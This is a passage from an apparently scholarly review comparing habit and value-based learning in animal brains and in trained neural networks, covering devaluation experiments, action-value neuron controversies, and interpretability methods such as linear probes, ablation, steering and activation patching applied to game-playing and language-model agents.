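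To test whether this signal drives learning, Greenstreet and colleagues also used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail on one side of the brain during sounds that called for a turn to the other side. Mice came to favour that turn. The preference built up over the session and didn't appear on individual stimulated trials, which suggests that the stimulation affected learning and did not directly cause the turns. Stimulating the ventral striatum at the same moment had no significant effect, and neither did stimulating the tail when the mouse reached a side port. Mice neither sought out nor avoided places where they received the stimulation, so it was apparently not rewarding.

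Destroying the tail of the striatum before training, or removing the dopamine neurons that supply it, slowed learning and lowered the best performance the mice reached. Briefly silencing the tail's output neurons made no difference early in training. It began to affect choices consistently once mice were right more than about 65% of the time, and the effect grew from there. The value-free account would predict this, because repetition can only strengthen a link after something else has made the mouse choose consistently.

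The study is good evidence that brains have the learning signal the value-free account needs, and that boosting this signal strengthens a link from sound to action without reward. It doesn't show that such links drive the behavior that survives devaluation, because Greenstreet and colleagues never devalued the water. Expert mice relied on the tail of the striatum to choose correctly, but they might still have stopped responding if they were no longer thirsty.

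The computer model that accompanies the experiments combines a value-free controller with a value-based one, which consists of an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts reward. The value-based controller can learn the task alone, but the two learn faster together, even though the value-free controller never learns it alone because it can only repeat its own random choices. In the version where the actor's weights decay with practice, the value-free controller gradually takes over, while the critic still stores the expected reward for each sound. A probe of the whole model would then find expected reward, even though the part that controls behaviour stores none. The "No" for value-free habit in the table's first column therefore applies only to the activations that drive the action.

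Greenstreet and colleagues also point out that links formed by repetition end up reflecting long-run value, because the mouse first repeated those actions to get reward. In an ordinary task, a probe for reward might therefore succeed by decoding habit strength. That is why the 40-cue agent has to press equally often for every cue.

### A proposed devaluation experiment for machines

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, November 2026) proposes a devaluation experiment for an artificial agent to help understand compulsive behaviour, in which people repeat an action despite its unwanted consequences. In an earlier experiment, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often kept responding for outcomes the experimenters had declared worthless, and they knew less about which response earned which outcome. This could be explained by either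 weak goal-directed control or excess habit, which is an overly strong link from cue to response.

The experimenters train two identical copies of an agent that learns from reward, one briefly and the other at length, much as rats in devaluation experiments earned either 120 or 360 rewards. They then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. They test both copies without feedback, check whether each has learned which response earns which outcome, and silence the pathway from cue to response.

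If the problem is weak goal-directed control, both copies should be about equally insensitive to devaluation and represent outcomes poorly, and silencing the pathway should not make them more sensitive. If the problem is excess habit, only the long-trained copy should keep responding after devaluation. It should still represent the outcomes, and silencing the pathway should make it sensitive to devaluation again.

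Schulz and Scheuber's weak goal-directed agent has a poor record of what pressing brings, whereas the goal-directed agent in the table has an accurate record that pressing brings pellets but an outdated idea of their worth. A probe for outcome identity should therefore succeed in the table's agent and do badly in theirs. Tests on people can check separately whether they know what an action brings and what that outcome is worth. Nebe and colleagues used a task in which participants gave cookies to aliens in exchange for diamonds worth 5, 10 or 100 points. Extra trials offered a choice between diamonds to check whether participants had learned what each was worth.

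Unlike rats, language models have been trained on text about habits, including the claim that long practice makes actions insensitive to their outcomes, and they might behave accordingly without having formed a habit. Schulz and Scheuber address this with a *told copy*, which is the same model before reward training, with a description of that training in its context. If the told copy also keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the description is enough to produce the behaviour, and the experiment can't show that learning from reward did anything more. If the told copy stops, reward training had an effect that the description didn't. Researchers first have to show that the copy can use such a description in some other task, because a small model may not be able to. Even then, Schulz and Scheuber regard the comparison as imperfect, since a description of training need not have the same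 effect as the training itself.

They would also ask language models from other developers to predict how the two copies will behave and what information they will contain. If these models predict the excess-habit pattern, finding it is not evidence for excess habit. Silencing is the most informative part of the design because it changes the network but not the input. If a model were only continuing a familiar story from its input, silencing should not change its answer.

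The design leaves out the repetition account in *Habits without values* because, as Schulz and Scheuber explain, it predicts the same results as excess habit under all of these interventions. They are right, and the problem extends to the other accounts of what a habit stores. Silencing a cue-to-response pathway would remove the stored content whether it is a cached value, a habit strength or a directly learned preference. Training on the 40 cues would allow the design to include the repetition account, because researchers could check whether the pathway carries reward size before silencing it.

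Finding the pathway is a more serious obstacle. The test requires an agent whose goal-directed and habitual parts researchers can tell apart, and Schulz and Scheuber say that current architectures rarely allow this. They have not run the experiment, and none of the 43 studies they reviewed on psychiatric or comparable states in machines used a told copy.

### Experiments that come close

No published study appears to have combined outcome devaluation with probes of a trained network. The work closest to the silencing test is *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2022), which predates the proposal. It describes an agent built from two recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier steps. One network chooses actions, and the other supplies a default policy. Training rewards the agent for doing well but penalises it for departing from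 the default and for making the default complicated, so frequent behaviour gradually becomes part of the default.

Moskovitz and colleagues simulated an agent that learned to press for reward, then gave it reward whether or not it pressed. The longer it had trained, the longer it kept pressing. Removing the default network made it adapt faster, as the excess-habit account predicts. But they changed only the link between pressing and reward, not the worth of the reward, and they did not probe for expected reward. They could also silence the habit pathway easily because they had built it as a separate network.

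Another of their simulations shows why it is risky to infer the stored quantity from behaviour. On a two-stage choice task like the one Gillan and colleagues used, the default network showed the pattern that researchers usually attribute to cached values. That network was trained to stay simple and close to the main policy, and a simple summary of good choices in that task happens to look like cached-value learning.

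In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) changed the goal instead of devaluing an outcome. They trained language models on recorded examples of household tasks, science tasks and online shopping, then replaced the task description with one for which the recorded next action was wrong. In most settings, the longer the models had trained, the more often they repeated the old action. Their attention to the task description, a measure of how strongly the network draws on that part of its input, fell over the same period. In one case, a model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

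This resembles an overtrained rat that knows the pellets are bad. Most of the training was imitation, which involves no reward, so the growing persistence probably doesn't come from cached values learned in that training. But one model trained on reward also became more persistent, and we can't tell from attention whether a network represents an outcome or its worth.

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) examines what happens when researchers remove a direction in a language model's activations that is related to how good or bad an outcome is. The actions the model announced in the turns before an outcome differed depending on whether the outcome was good or bad. Removing the direction from the original model reduced this difference by 1.8%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. After the model had trained on reward in mazes, removing the direction reduced the difference by 19.3%.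 Training on reward can evidently make behaviour depend more on such a direction, though about four fifths of the difference remained without it.

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a much wider gap between what a network represents and what it does. They trained linear probes to read the relative values of possible actions from three language models navigating a grid or shopping online. In the grid, a move's value depended on how far it left the agent from the goal. In 34% to 58% of grid positions, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%.

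Steering along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues then estimated how activations naturally differ between situations in which the actions have different values. Steering along those differences changed choices more reliably, especially in later layers. The best direction for decoding value may not be the one through which value affects behaviour. If lowering a readout leaves pressing unchanged, researchers need to try other value-related directions before concluding that the habit is value-free.

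## How to test that a decoded value is represented and used

To say that a network presses a lever because it expects food, researchers have to show that its activations encode expected reward and that this encoding affects its choices. They can test for the encoding with probes and for its effect by editing the activations, but both methods can give misleading results.

### Fitting a value probe

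Researchers first choose the number the probe should predict. They run the trained network through many situations and record that number along with the activations h at one layer. They then fit the probe, usually with a penalty on large weights so that it fits less noise, and measure its error on situations not used in the fit.

Value probes are most often fitted to the return, the total reward the agent collected after a given state. Returns are easy to record, but a probe fitted to them estimates future reward, and the network may represent a different value or none at all. Suppose researchers collect new returns after devaluation, now 0 for pellets and unchanged for sugar water, and fit a new probe. If the activations encode both the food and its old worth, along separate directions, the new probe will read about 0.5 for a pellet cue that used to earn 4, even though the agent's cached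 value for that cue is still 3.98. The lower reading comes from the returns used to train the probe. To track the agent's own value, researchers have to fit the probe before devaluation and keep it fixed afterward.

Single returns are also noisy. Suppose five equally common cues have average returns of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each press returns either twice the cue's average or nothing, with equal chance. The differences between cues contribute a variance of 2 and chance contributes 11, so even a perfect probe explains only 2/13 of the variance, about 15%. Averaging the returns for each situation before fitting removes most of this noise.

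Another target for a probe is the critic's output, which is at least an estimate that part of the learning system made. When the critic shares its layers with the policy, as in Brown and Young's maze agents, a probe will almost certainly find this estimate there. A separate critic allows a more informative test, especially in states where it is wrong. Researchers can train a probe on the policy's activations to predict returns in states where the critic is accurate, then test it in states where the critic overestimates them. If the probe overestimates them too, the policy's activations probably encode an expected return and not just facts about the game.

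In a designed task such as the 40-cue one, the target can be the reward size. The experimenter sets it, so it has no noise and doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.

### When a probe finds a value that is not there

Holding out whole cues when training a probe, as in the 40-cue task, prevents it from predicting value on the test cues from memorised cue-reward pairs, but some tasks have too few distinct situations to hold any out.

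*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a way to measure how much a probe memorises. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe that was itself a small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its extra power went almost entirely into memorising. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network probe.

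Value is a quantity and not a label, so the comparison needs errors instead of percentages correct. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets, refits the probe ten times and reports

1 − (error on the real targets / error on the shuffled targets)

A score of 1 means a perfect probe, and 0 means that it does no better than on shuffled targets. For a value probe, the shuffle should move reward sizes between cues but keep all the records of one cue together, so that the probe has something consistent to memorise. The control is informative only when the test includes familiar cues, because memorisation cannot help a probe predict random labels for new ones.

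A probe can also do well by using how much of the episode has passed, because in many games expected reward rises as the goal gets closer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a similar problem. Its probes predicted which activations from a language model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run, and activations from early in the reasoning worked more often. One control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they were using more than position. The equivalent for a value probe is to shuffle returns among states that are equally far into their episodes.

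One weakness of control tasks is that a low selectivity score can reflect the layer as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. It got 74.48% of random part-of-speech labels right, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other tests in the same paper pointed the opposite way. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a probe's success on random labels doesn't depend on the activations. Hewitt and Liang's results also suggest that it does. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, possibly because a word's identity is easier to read from the first.

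A probe may also compute value from the input. If reward depends on the distance to a goal, a picture of the scene already contains the value, and so do the activations of any network that passes the picture along. Researchers should fit the same probe to the raw input and to an untrained network of the same design. They need both because even random weights can mix the input in ways that make a quantity easier for a linear probe to read.

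In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained policies to pick up an object with a robot arm. Some policies received camera images, and others received a compressed code of each image from a separate network that had already learned to reconstruct the scene. Reward increased as the gripper approached the object. When they reduced the policies' activations to three dimensions and coloured each point by reward, states with similar rewards lay close together. The same was true of an untrained policy that received the codes, but not of an untrained policy that received images, so the order evidently came from the codes.

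This evidence consists of plots judged by eye, each drawn from three successful episodes. In a successful episode the gripper generally gets closer to the object, so successive moments have similar inputs and similar rewards, which alone would produce a smooth colour gradient. Still, if the only plot had come from a trained policy, it would have looked as if the policy had learned about reward.

Action probability is the hardest confound to rule out, because agents tend to press more readily for larger rewards. One solution is to compare only cues for which the agent presses equally often. Another is to predict value from the policy's output scores and then check whether adding the activations improves the prediction. The second method can be too strict. With a softmax, the log odds of pressing are (Q(press) − Q(wait))/T, so if waiting never earns anything, they equal the value of pressing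 divided by the temperature. Controlling for them would then remove a real cached value as well. The task therefore needs to vary the reward for waiting too.

### The dispute over action-value neurons

Neuroscientists have argued about the same problem in brains. Many studies had reported that neurons in the striatum encode action values, the Q(s,a) of reinforcement learning. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) reviewed these studies in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* and concluded that each was open to at least one of two errors.

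In the usual experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions whose chances of reward change from one block of trials to the next. Researchers fit a Q-learning model to its choices, calculate the values of the two actions, Q₁ and Q₂, for every trial, and regress each neuron's spike count on both. They call a neuron an action-value neuron if its activity is significantly related to exactly one of the two values.

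Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tested this method on simulated neurons. It identified only 42% of the neurons that did encode one action value, mainly because spike counts are noisy. It also classified 42% of neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, unrelated to the task, as action-value neurons, when chance would give just under 10%. The method made the same kind of error on real recordings from unrelated experiments. When these were paired with action values from simulated sessions, it classified 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as action-value neurons.

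The error arises because action values and firing rates both change slowly, and two slow series often rise or fall together by accident. By a standard approximation, if successive values correlate at a in one series and at b in the other, n trials are worth only about

n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

independent ones. The simulated sessions had 174 trials on average. With a = b = 0.95, they would be worth about nine. A test that counts 174 will keep finding relationships that aren't there. Longer recordings don't help, and for a randomly drifting neuron they make a false positive more likely.

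The other error, which is unrelated to drift, is mistaking neurons that encode choice probability for action-value neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an agent that learns by a version of REINFORCE. It stores only a tendency to choose action 1 and never estimates reward. They gave it neurons that fire in proportion to the probability of that choice, and the method classified 38% of these neurons as action-value neurons.

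This happens because researchers can fit a Q-learning model to any agent's choices, including this one's. In the fitted model, the probability of action 1 depends on Q₁ − Q₂, so a neuron that follows this probability is correlated with both values, in opposite directions. Because the neuron's spikes are noisy, often only one correlation reaches significance, and researchers using this method treat the other as absent. Many studies add the animal's choice to the regression to guard against this, but in the simulation that reduced the error only from 38% to 36%.

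To deal with drift, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed a permutation test, which checks whether a neuron's activity fits the action values of its own session better than the action values of other sessions. They applied it to earlier recordings of 214 neurons in rat basal ganglia, a group of regions that includes the striatum. The share of apparent action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. But in simulations, the test found only 29% of the true action-value neurons.

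To tell policy neurons from action-value neurons, they test whether activity correlates with both the sum and the difference of the two action values. The covariance of Q₁ + Q₂ with Q₁ − Q₂ is Var(Q₁) − Var(Q₂), so the sum and difference are uncorrelated if both values have equal variance. A policy neuron's activity then correlates only with the difference, while that of a neuron encoding Q₁ correlates with both. The experimenter randomly mixes trials with different reward probabilities, marks each type with a colour, and relates activity late in the session to the true probabilities. In simulations, 32% of action-value neurons passed the tests for both sum and difference, compared with 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of drifting neurons.

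The sum of the values provides the information that choices leave out. It is 3 for the rat with values of (2, 1) and 19 for the rat with values of (10, 9).

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein claimed only that nobody had properly shown action values in the striatum, not that it has none. The main reply came from a group whose own recordings were in question. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalysed data from 27 rats with four stricter tests, after checking on simulated neurons that none gave too many false positives. The first was the permutation test, the second compared each neuron with simulated sessions, and the other two scrambled the timing of each neuron's activity while preserving how slowly it varied. With the last three tests, they found significant action-value signals in every region except the dorsolateral striatum.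 With the permutation test, they found fewer, but still more than chance in several regions, including other parts of the striatum.

Shin and colleagues also argued that the permutation test can be too strict. In their experiments, the better side switched at the start of every block, and blocks were about the same length in every session. Action values from one session therefore resembled those from another, or their mirror image, so the activity of a true action-value neuron could fit action values from the wrong session nearly as well as those from its own.

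Some neurons followed the sum of the action values, some the difference, and some both. In rats, the sum was the stronger signal in every region. Policy alone can't explain neurons that follow the sum. But in several regions, including the ventral striatum, the sum and the difference were both better represented than the value of either single action. This is good evidence that rat brains track expected reward, but weaker evidence that rats choose by comparing stored action values.

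Controls for slow drift have since become common. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* compares its recordings with simulated sessions to control for it. Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, used comparisons that preserve slow changes and found that 20.2% of striatal neurons encoded action value in mice working for stimulation of their dopamine neurons. When they decoded value from groups of neurons, they fitted separate decoders for left and right choices so that the decoders couldn't rely on which way the mouse had turned. Yet REINFORCE and other policy models fitted the mice's choices about as well as Q-learning, which Pan-Vazquez and colleagues say they chose for convenience. They therefore looked for action values from a model that the behavioural data didn't clearly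 favour over the alternatives.

Researchers can use the same kind of test to look for a value-free habit. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (2026), Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues described mice's choices with two running averages. P averaged past choices regardless of reward, much like habit strength, and R combined choices with their rewards. In a permutation test, activity in part of the secondary motor cortex before the mouse moved reflected P but not R, even after the researchers accounted for the upcoming choice. They couldn't rule out that the area encodes P + R, because P influenced these mice's choices more than three times as strongly as R and so dominates the sum.

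A network with frozen weights has no electrodes to drift, but successive frames of a game or passages of a text are still similar. Researchers should therefore treat the episode as the unit of analysis, hold out whole episodes when fitting the probe, and check that activations predict the returns of their own episode better than those of other episodes. This check will be too strict if all episodes follow a similar course, as it was in Shin and colleagues' study of rats.

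### When a probe misses a value

A network can encode value in a form that a linear probe can't read. Suppose one activation equals the reward size for pellet cues and minus the reward size for sugar-water cues, while another indicates which food the cue predicts. With equal numbers of both kinds of cue, the best linear fit explains none of the variation in reward size, because recovering it requires multiplying the two activations. A probe with a hidden layer could recover the reward size, and so could two linear probes, one for each food. A hidden layer makes memorising a problem again, but Hewitt and Liang found that a smaller layer reduced this problem. With ten hidden units instead of a thousand, their probe kept its accuracy of about 97% and its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6.

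Researchers may also miss a value because it appears only in later layers or, for an action chunk, only just before the first step. Probing every layer at every step solves this but produces many results, and the best of them will look good partly by luck. Researchers can correct for that luck by choosing the layer on one set of cues and reporting the result on another.

Values can also exist only in the weights. For example, a layer might have one unit for each cue, which is 1 when that cue is present and 0 otherwise, and the weight from each unit to the score for pressing might equal that cue's cached value. The network then chooses by cached values, but the layer contains only the identity of the cue, so a probe for reward will fail on cues held out of the fit. Value first appears in the score for pressing, where it is hard to distinguish from a learned preference. A failed probe of the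 earlier layers therefore doesn't rule out a cached value.

When a probe fails to find a value signal, researchers can test its sensitivity by adding an artificial one to the recorded activations and measuring how strong it must be for the probe to detect it. If the probe misses an artificial signal as strong as those for other quantities the network encodes, its original failure is only weak evidence that the network does not represent value.

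### Ablation, steering and patching

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein later argued more generally, in *Do Retinal Neurons Also Represent Somatosensory Inputs?*, that neurons' responses are not enough to determine what they do. The same holds for a trained network's activations. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) mention a language model in which a linear probe could decode the moral framing of a question, although the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

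To test use, researchers change the activations. Let u be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The three standard edits are:

Ablation: h ← h − (u·h)u

Steering: h ← h + cu

Patching from run A into run B: h_B ← h_B + (u·h_A − u·h_B)u

Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the information along u. Setting the component to its average is often better than setting it to zero, because zero may represent an unusually high or low value. Steering tests whether increasing or decreasing the component by an amount c, chosen by the researcher, changes behaviour. Patching gives the component a value it had in another run, although the combination with the rest of h_B may still be new to the network.

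In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which repeats the ablation. They fitted a linear probe for a property such as part of speech to BERT, a language model, and removed the direction it found. They then fitted another probe to what remained, and continued until no linear probe could decode the property. They measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting missing words, and compared this with the effect of removing equally many random directions. How well a probe could decode a property was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

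For habits, amnesic probing has the same weakness as the regressions on action values. If value and the tendency to press are correlated across cues, repeatedly removing everything that predicts value will also remove the tendency to press, so a fall in pressing doesn't show that the network used value. Ablation can also miss a value that the network uses, because other parts of the network may hold a copy or compensate for the loss. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite evidence that language models have backup components that become active only after an ablation.

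Removing a random direction is a weak control for removing the value direction. In a layer of 512 activations, a random direction carries on average 1/512 of the squared length of h, whereas the direction of a strongly encoded value may carry much more. Removing the value direction then disturbs the network more, whatever that direction encodes. A fair control changes h by the same amount, for instance by removing a direction that varies just as much but encodes something else, such as the position of the food tray.

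Steering allows a more exact test, because an account of how the agent chooses predicts the effect of every dose. To lower a probe's readout by 1, researchers add −w/(w·w) to h, where w is the probe's weight vector. For a cached-value agent with a softmax temperature of 1 and a cue worth 3.98, lowering the readout by 1, 2 or 3 should reduce pressing from 98% to 95%, 88% or 73%. Raising the readout should increase pressing, which is easier to see for a cue worth 1, where pressing starts at 73%. Damage to the network, by contrast, tends to impair behaviour whether the readout is raised or lowered, often suddenly above some dose. Large doses also create activations that never occur naturally, so researchers should keep the readout within the range seen in ordinary runs.

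The edit should also be specific to the action whose value it targets. If an agent can press, wait or groom, lowering the value of pressing makes waiting and grooming more likely, but under a softmax the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. The edit should leave intact abilities that don't depend on the value of pressing, such as finding the food tray.

Lebedeva and colleagues used some of these controls when they silenced the part of the secondary motor cortex that reflected past choices. Silencing it while a mouse was choosing made the mouse less likely to repeat its previous choice. Silencing it after the outcome didn't have this effect, and neither did silencing the nearby medial prefrontal cortex during the choice. The mice could still move, though they responded more slowly. Past rewards also influenced their choices less, so the area seems to do more than support repetition.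 Silencing a whole area ablates all its signals at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

### Edits that act through unused pathways

An edit can pass several of these controls and still lead to a false conclusion. Makelov and colleagues showed how patching can make a network appear to use information it doesn't use.

Suppose a layer has two activations, x and y. Activation x tracks reward size but has no effect on later layers. Activation y drives pressing but is 0 for every cue. The layer is at (2, 0) for a cue worth 2 and at (0, 0) for a worthless cue. Researchers patch from the first run into the second along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The runs differ by √2 along this direction, so the patched layer is at (1, 1). Pressing increases because y is now 1, and the researchers wrongly conclude that the network uses value. Without the patch, reward never affects pressing. The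 patch increased pressing only because moving along the diagonal turned a difference in x into a change in y.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model, using a task that requires identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz's summary, patching one learned direction in a middle layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. Makelov and colleagues also connect the effect to fact editing, where changing a layer's weights can alter the model's output even if that layer never stored the fact.

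Researchers can check for this in two ways. First, they can remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patch only what remains. In the example, only y remains, and the effect disappears because y is the same in both runs. Second, they can patch the whole layer, which would move the activation to (2, 0) and leave pressing unchanged.

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why patching part of a layer can do more than patching all of it. For small changes, the effect of patching along a direction d of length 1 is

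(g·d)(d·Δ)

Δ is the difference between the two runs' activations, and g measures how strongly each activation affects the output. The effects of patching along each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to g·Δ, the effect of patching everything. In the example, Δ = (2, 0) and g = (0, 1). Patching along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 1 and patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, has an effect of −1, so the total is 0. One direction can have a larger effect than the full patch only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

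A method that searches for the direction with the largest effect will therefore tend to find one and leave out another that counteracts it. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this for distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces the desired output. In a small language model judging a film review, patching one such direction just before the output moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the whole review. Across six models, they examined 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence region where patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. Patching the learned direction had a significant positive effect in 4,300 of these combinations, though the effect was usually small. When they retrained the direction to match the effect of patching the whole state rather than to maximise the effect, most of the excess disappeared.

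They recommend reporting the effect of patching each learned direction next to the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. If patching the direction has an effect but patching the whole state doesn't, the result isn't evidence that the network uses that place. For value, this favours simple directions, such as the difference between the average activations for high and low rewards. Outside the name task, patching directions of this kind had about 0.88 times the effect of patching the whole state, and the directions weren't trained to increase that effect.

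The comparison doesn't catch every illusion. In a three-activation example that Makelov and colleagues use, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so comparing the size of their effects doesn't expose it. In addition, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only patching, and their numbers don't apply to steering or ablation.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that such an effect may be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". A pathway that is inactive on the tested inputs might be active on others, and finding it would then be a discovery about the network. But researchers studying habits want to explain the press in an ordinary devaluation test, and a pathway that stays inactive throughout that test can't produce it, even if it does something elsewhere.

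Even a sound edit may not distinguish a cached value from a learned preference, because a preference can match the difference between two values, though not their level. Researchers therefore need to test a choice that depends on the level. Suppose the agent sees two cues at once and can press for only one. With the first cue, pressing has earned 4 and waiting 3. With the second, pressing has earned 1 and waiting 0. A cached-value agent should press for the first cue, while an agent that learned its preferences separately for each cue should be close to indifferent. If an edit that lowers the level readout for the first cue removes the preference for it, and an equally large edit in another direction doesn't, the agent is very likely using a stored value.

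## Expected reward in game-playing policies

Several studies have looked for expected reward inside networks that play games, and one decoded it almost perfectly. These studies can show whether trained policies encode expected reward and, in a few cases, whether the encoded information affects the policies' moves, though they were not designed to test theories of habit.

### A near-perfect probe in Sokoban

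The most accurate value probe comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 1.29 million weights on four-box levels. The reward was −0.1 for each step, +1 for placing a box on a target, −1 for removing one, and +10 for completing the level. After two billion steps of training, the network solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels.

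Linear probes were trained to predict the critic's output from the network's activations, and scored by R², the share of the output's variation that a probe explains. Probes that read one layer's activations for the whole grid explained 97.7% to 99.7%, depending on the layer. Probes that read the activations for a single square explained 41.0% to 79.2%. Probes that read the average of the activations over all squares still explained 95.2% to 99.5%, so they needed little information about where anything was.

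Taufeeque and colleagues think these probes probably measure how many squares the agent will step on. Other probes had shown that the network encodes its future moves square by square, so an average over the grid would reflect how much of the route remains. In Sokoban, the length of the remaining route almost determines the expected reward. The training objective discounted reward by a factor of 0.97 per step, so the bonus of 10 is worth 7.6 if the agent will finish on its tenth move from now and 4.1 if on its thirtieth.

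On this reading, the network encodes a route and the probe adds up the reward along it. The critic's estimate requires that sum, but the policy may not. As in Brown and Young's maze agents, the policy and the critic each apply a linear layer to the same final activations (256 here), so a probe would almost certainly find the critic's estimate there whether or not the policy used it.

The weights of such a network allow a more direct check. The agent's choice depends only on the differences between the scores of the four moves, so at most three independent directions in the space of 256 numbers can affect it. The critic's estimate depends on a single direction, which may lie entirely outside the space spanned by those three. A random direction would have, on average, 3/256 (about 1.2%) of its squared length in that space. If the critic's direction overlapped no more than that, the finished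 estimate would have almost no direct effect on the move. Value in earlier layers could still influence the move by another route.

It also matters which value we probe for, because the critic estimates only V(s), which can't favour one move over another. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the single-square probe was reading off the values of different plans and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. They edited the network's activations along the directions of four other probes, but report no such edit for the value probe.

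### Pong with a separate critic

If the policy and the critic are separate networks, information about value can't enter the policy's activations through layers shared with the critic. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues mostly studied an agent with separate networks, which learned two-player Pong by playing against itself and earlier versions of itself. They trained it with PPO, a common algorithm in which a critic's estimates guide changes to the policy.

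They wanted to find value without giving the probe any examples of it. In Pong one player's gain is the other's loss, so if s and s′ are the same moment seen from the two sides, a value readout f should satisfy f(s) + f(s′) = 0. They trained the probe to minimise

(f(s) + f(s′))² + α[(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²]

The first term penalises readouts that don't cancel out. A probe could satisfy it by giving 0 for everything, so the second term, with weight α, pushes the readouts toward 1 or −1.

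Some versions of this method found directions in late layers of the critic that behaved like value. In the policy network, the method found directions for which side of the court the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Changing α made little difference.

The formula helps explain this failure. A probe that gives 1 when the ball is on the player's side and −1 when it is on the other side satisfies both terms, so its loss is 0. A probe that correctly gives 0 for both players in an even rally has a loss of 2α. This agent's critic rated the game as roughly even until the ball had passed a player, so for most of a rally the critic's own output would have had a higher loss than a probe that tracked only the ball's position. The method's failure in the policy network is therefore poor evidence that the policy lacked a value.

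Dumas and colleagues also trained probes with the critic's outputs as labels, and these did recover value from the policy network. But if the critic's estimate stays flat until the ball has gone past, a probe could reproduce much of its variation just by detecting that event, which might be easy to do from any network that processes the screen. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quantify how well their probes matched either the true future reward or the agent's own estimate, so their results can't be compared quantitatively with the Sokoban result or with a probe fitted to the raw screen.

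A reader of the study suggested a better test in which the paddle is moved so that it misses the ball by increasing amounts. A readout of expected reward should fall as a miss becomes likely, while the ball is still in play, whereas a readout of which side of the court the ball is on should not change until the ball crosses.

### Why a separate policy still contains value

The largest comparison of shared and separate networks is *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025). The team trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. They estimated mutual information rather than fitting linear probes. Mutual information measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about another quantity, however they encode it. For value, that quantity was the discounted reward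 the agent later collected.

The table gives the changes reported for PPO when the policy and critic had separate networks rather than one shared network.

| Information in the activations about | Policy network | Critic network |
|---|---|---|
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive frames | +23% | −48% |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |

The networks specialised, with the policy keeping more information about actions and the critic more about the level. But information about future reward also increased in the policy network, even though it was no longer trained to predict reward.

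Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The policy network might have become better at extracting value information from the screen, perhaps because the critic's estimates guide its updates. Or the agent might have been visiting parts of the games where the screen was more informative about future reward. To test these explanations, they divided the value information in the policy's activations by the value information in the screens. The policy network retained 89.3% of the available information when it shared layers with the critic and 90.1% when it didn't, a difference well within the margin of error. But the screens had become more informative, so the critic had apparently changed which situations the agent got into without making the policy network better at extracting value.

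A policy network can thus pass on about nine tenths of the value information in its input without being trained to predict value. This makes the raw-input control essential for a separate policy too. Mutual information doesn't measure whether the network has made value easier to read. For example, a linear probe may be unable to extract the distance to a goal from a picture of a maze until the network has traced the route.

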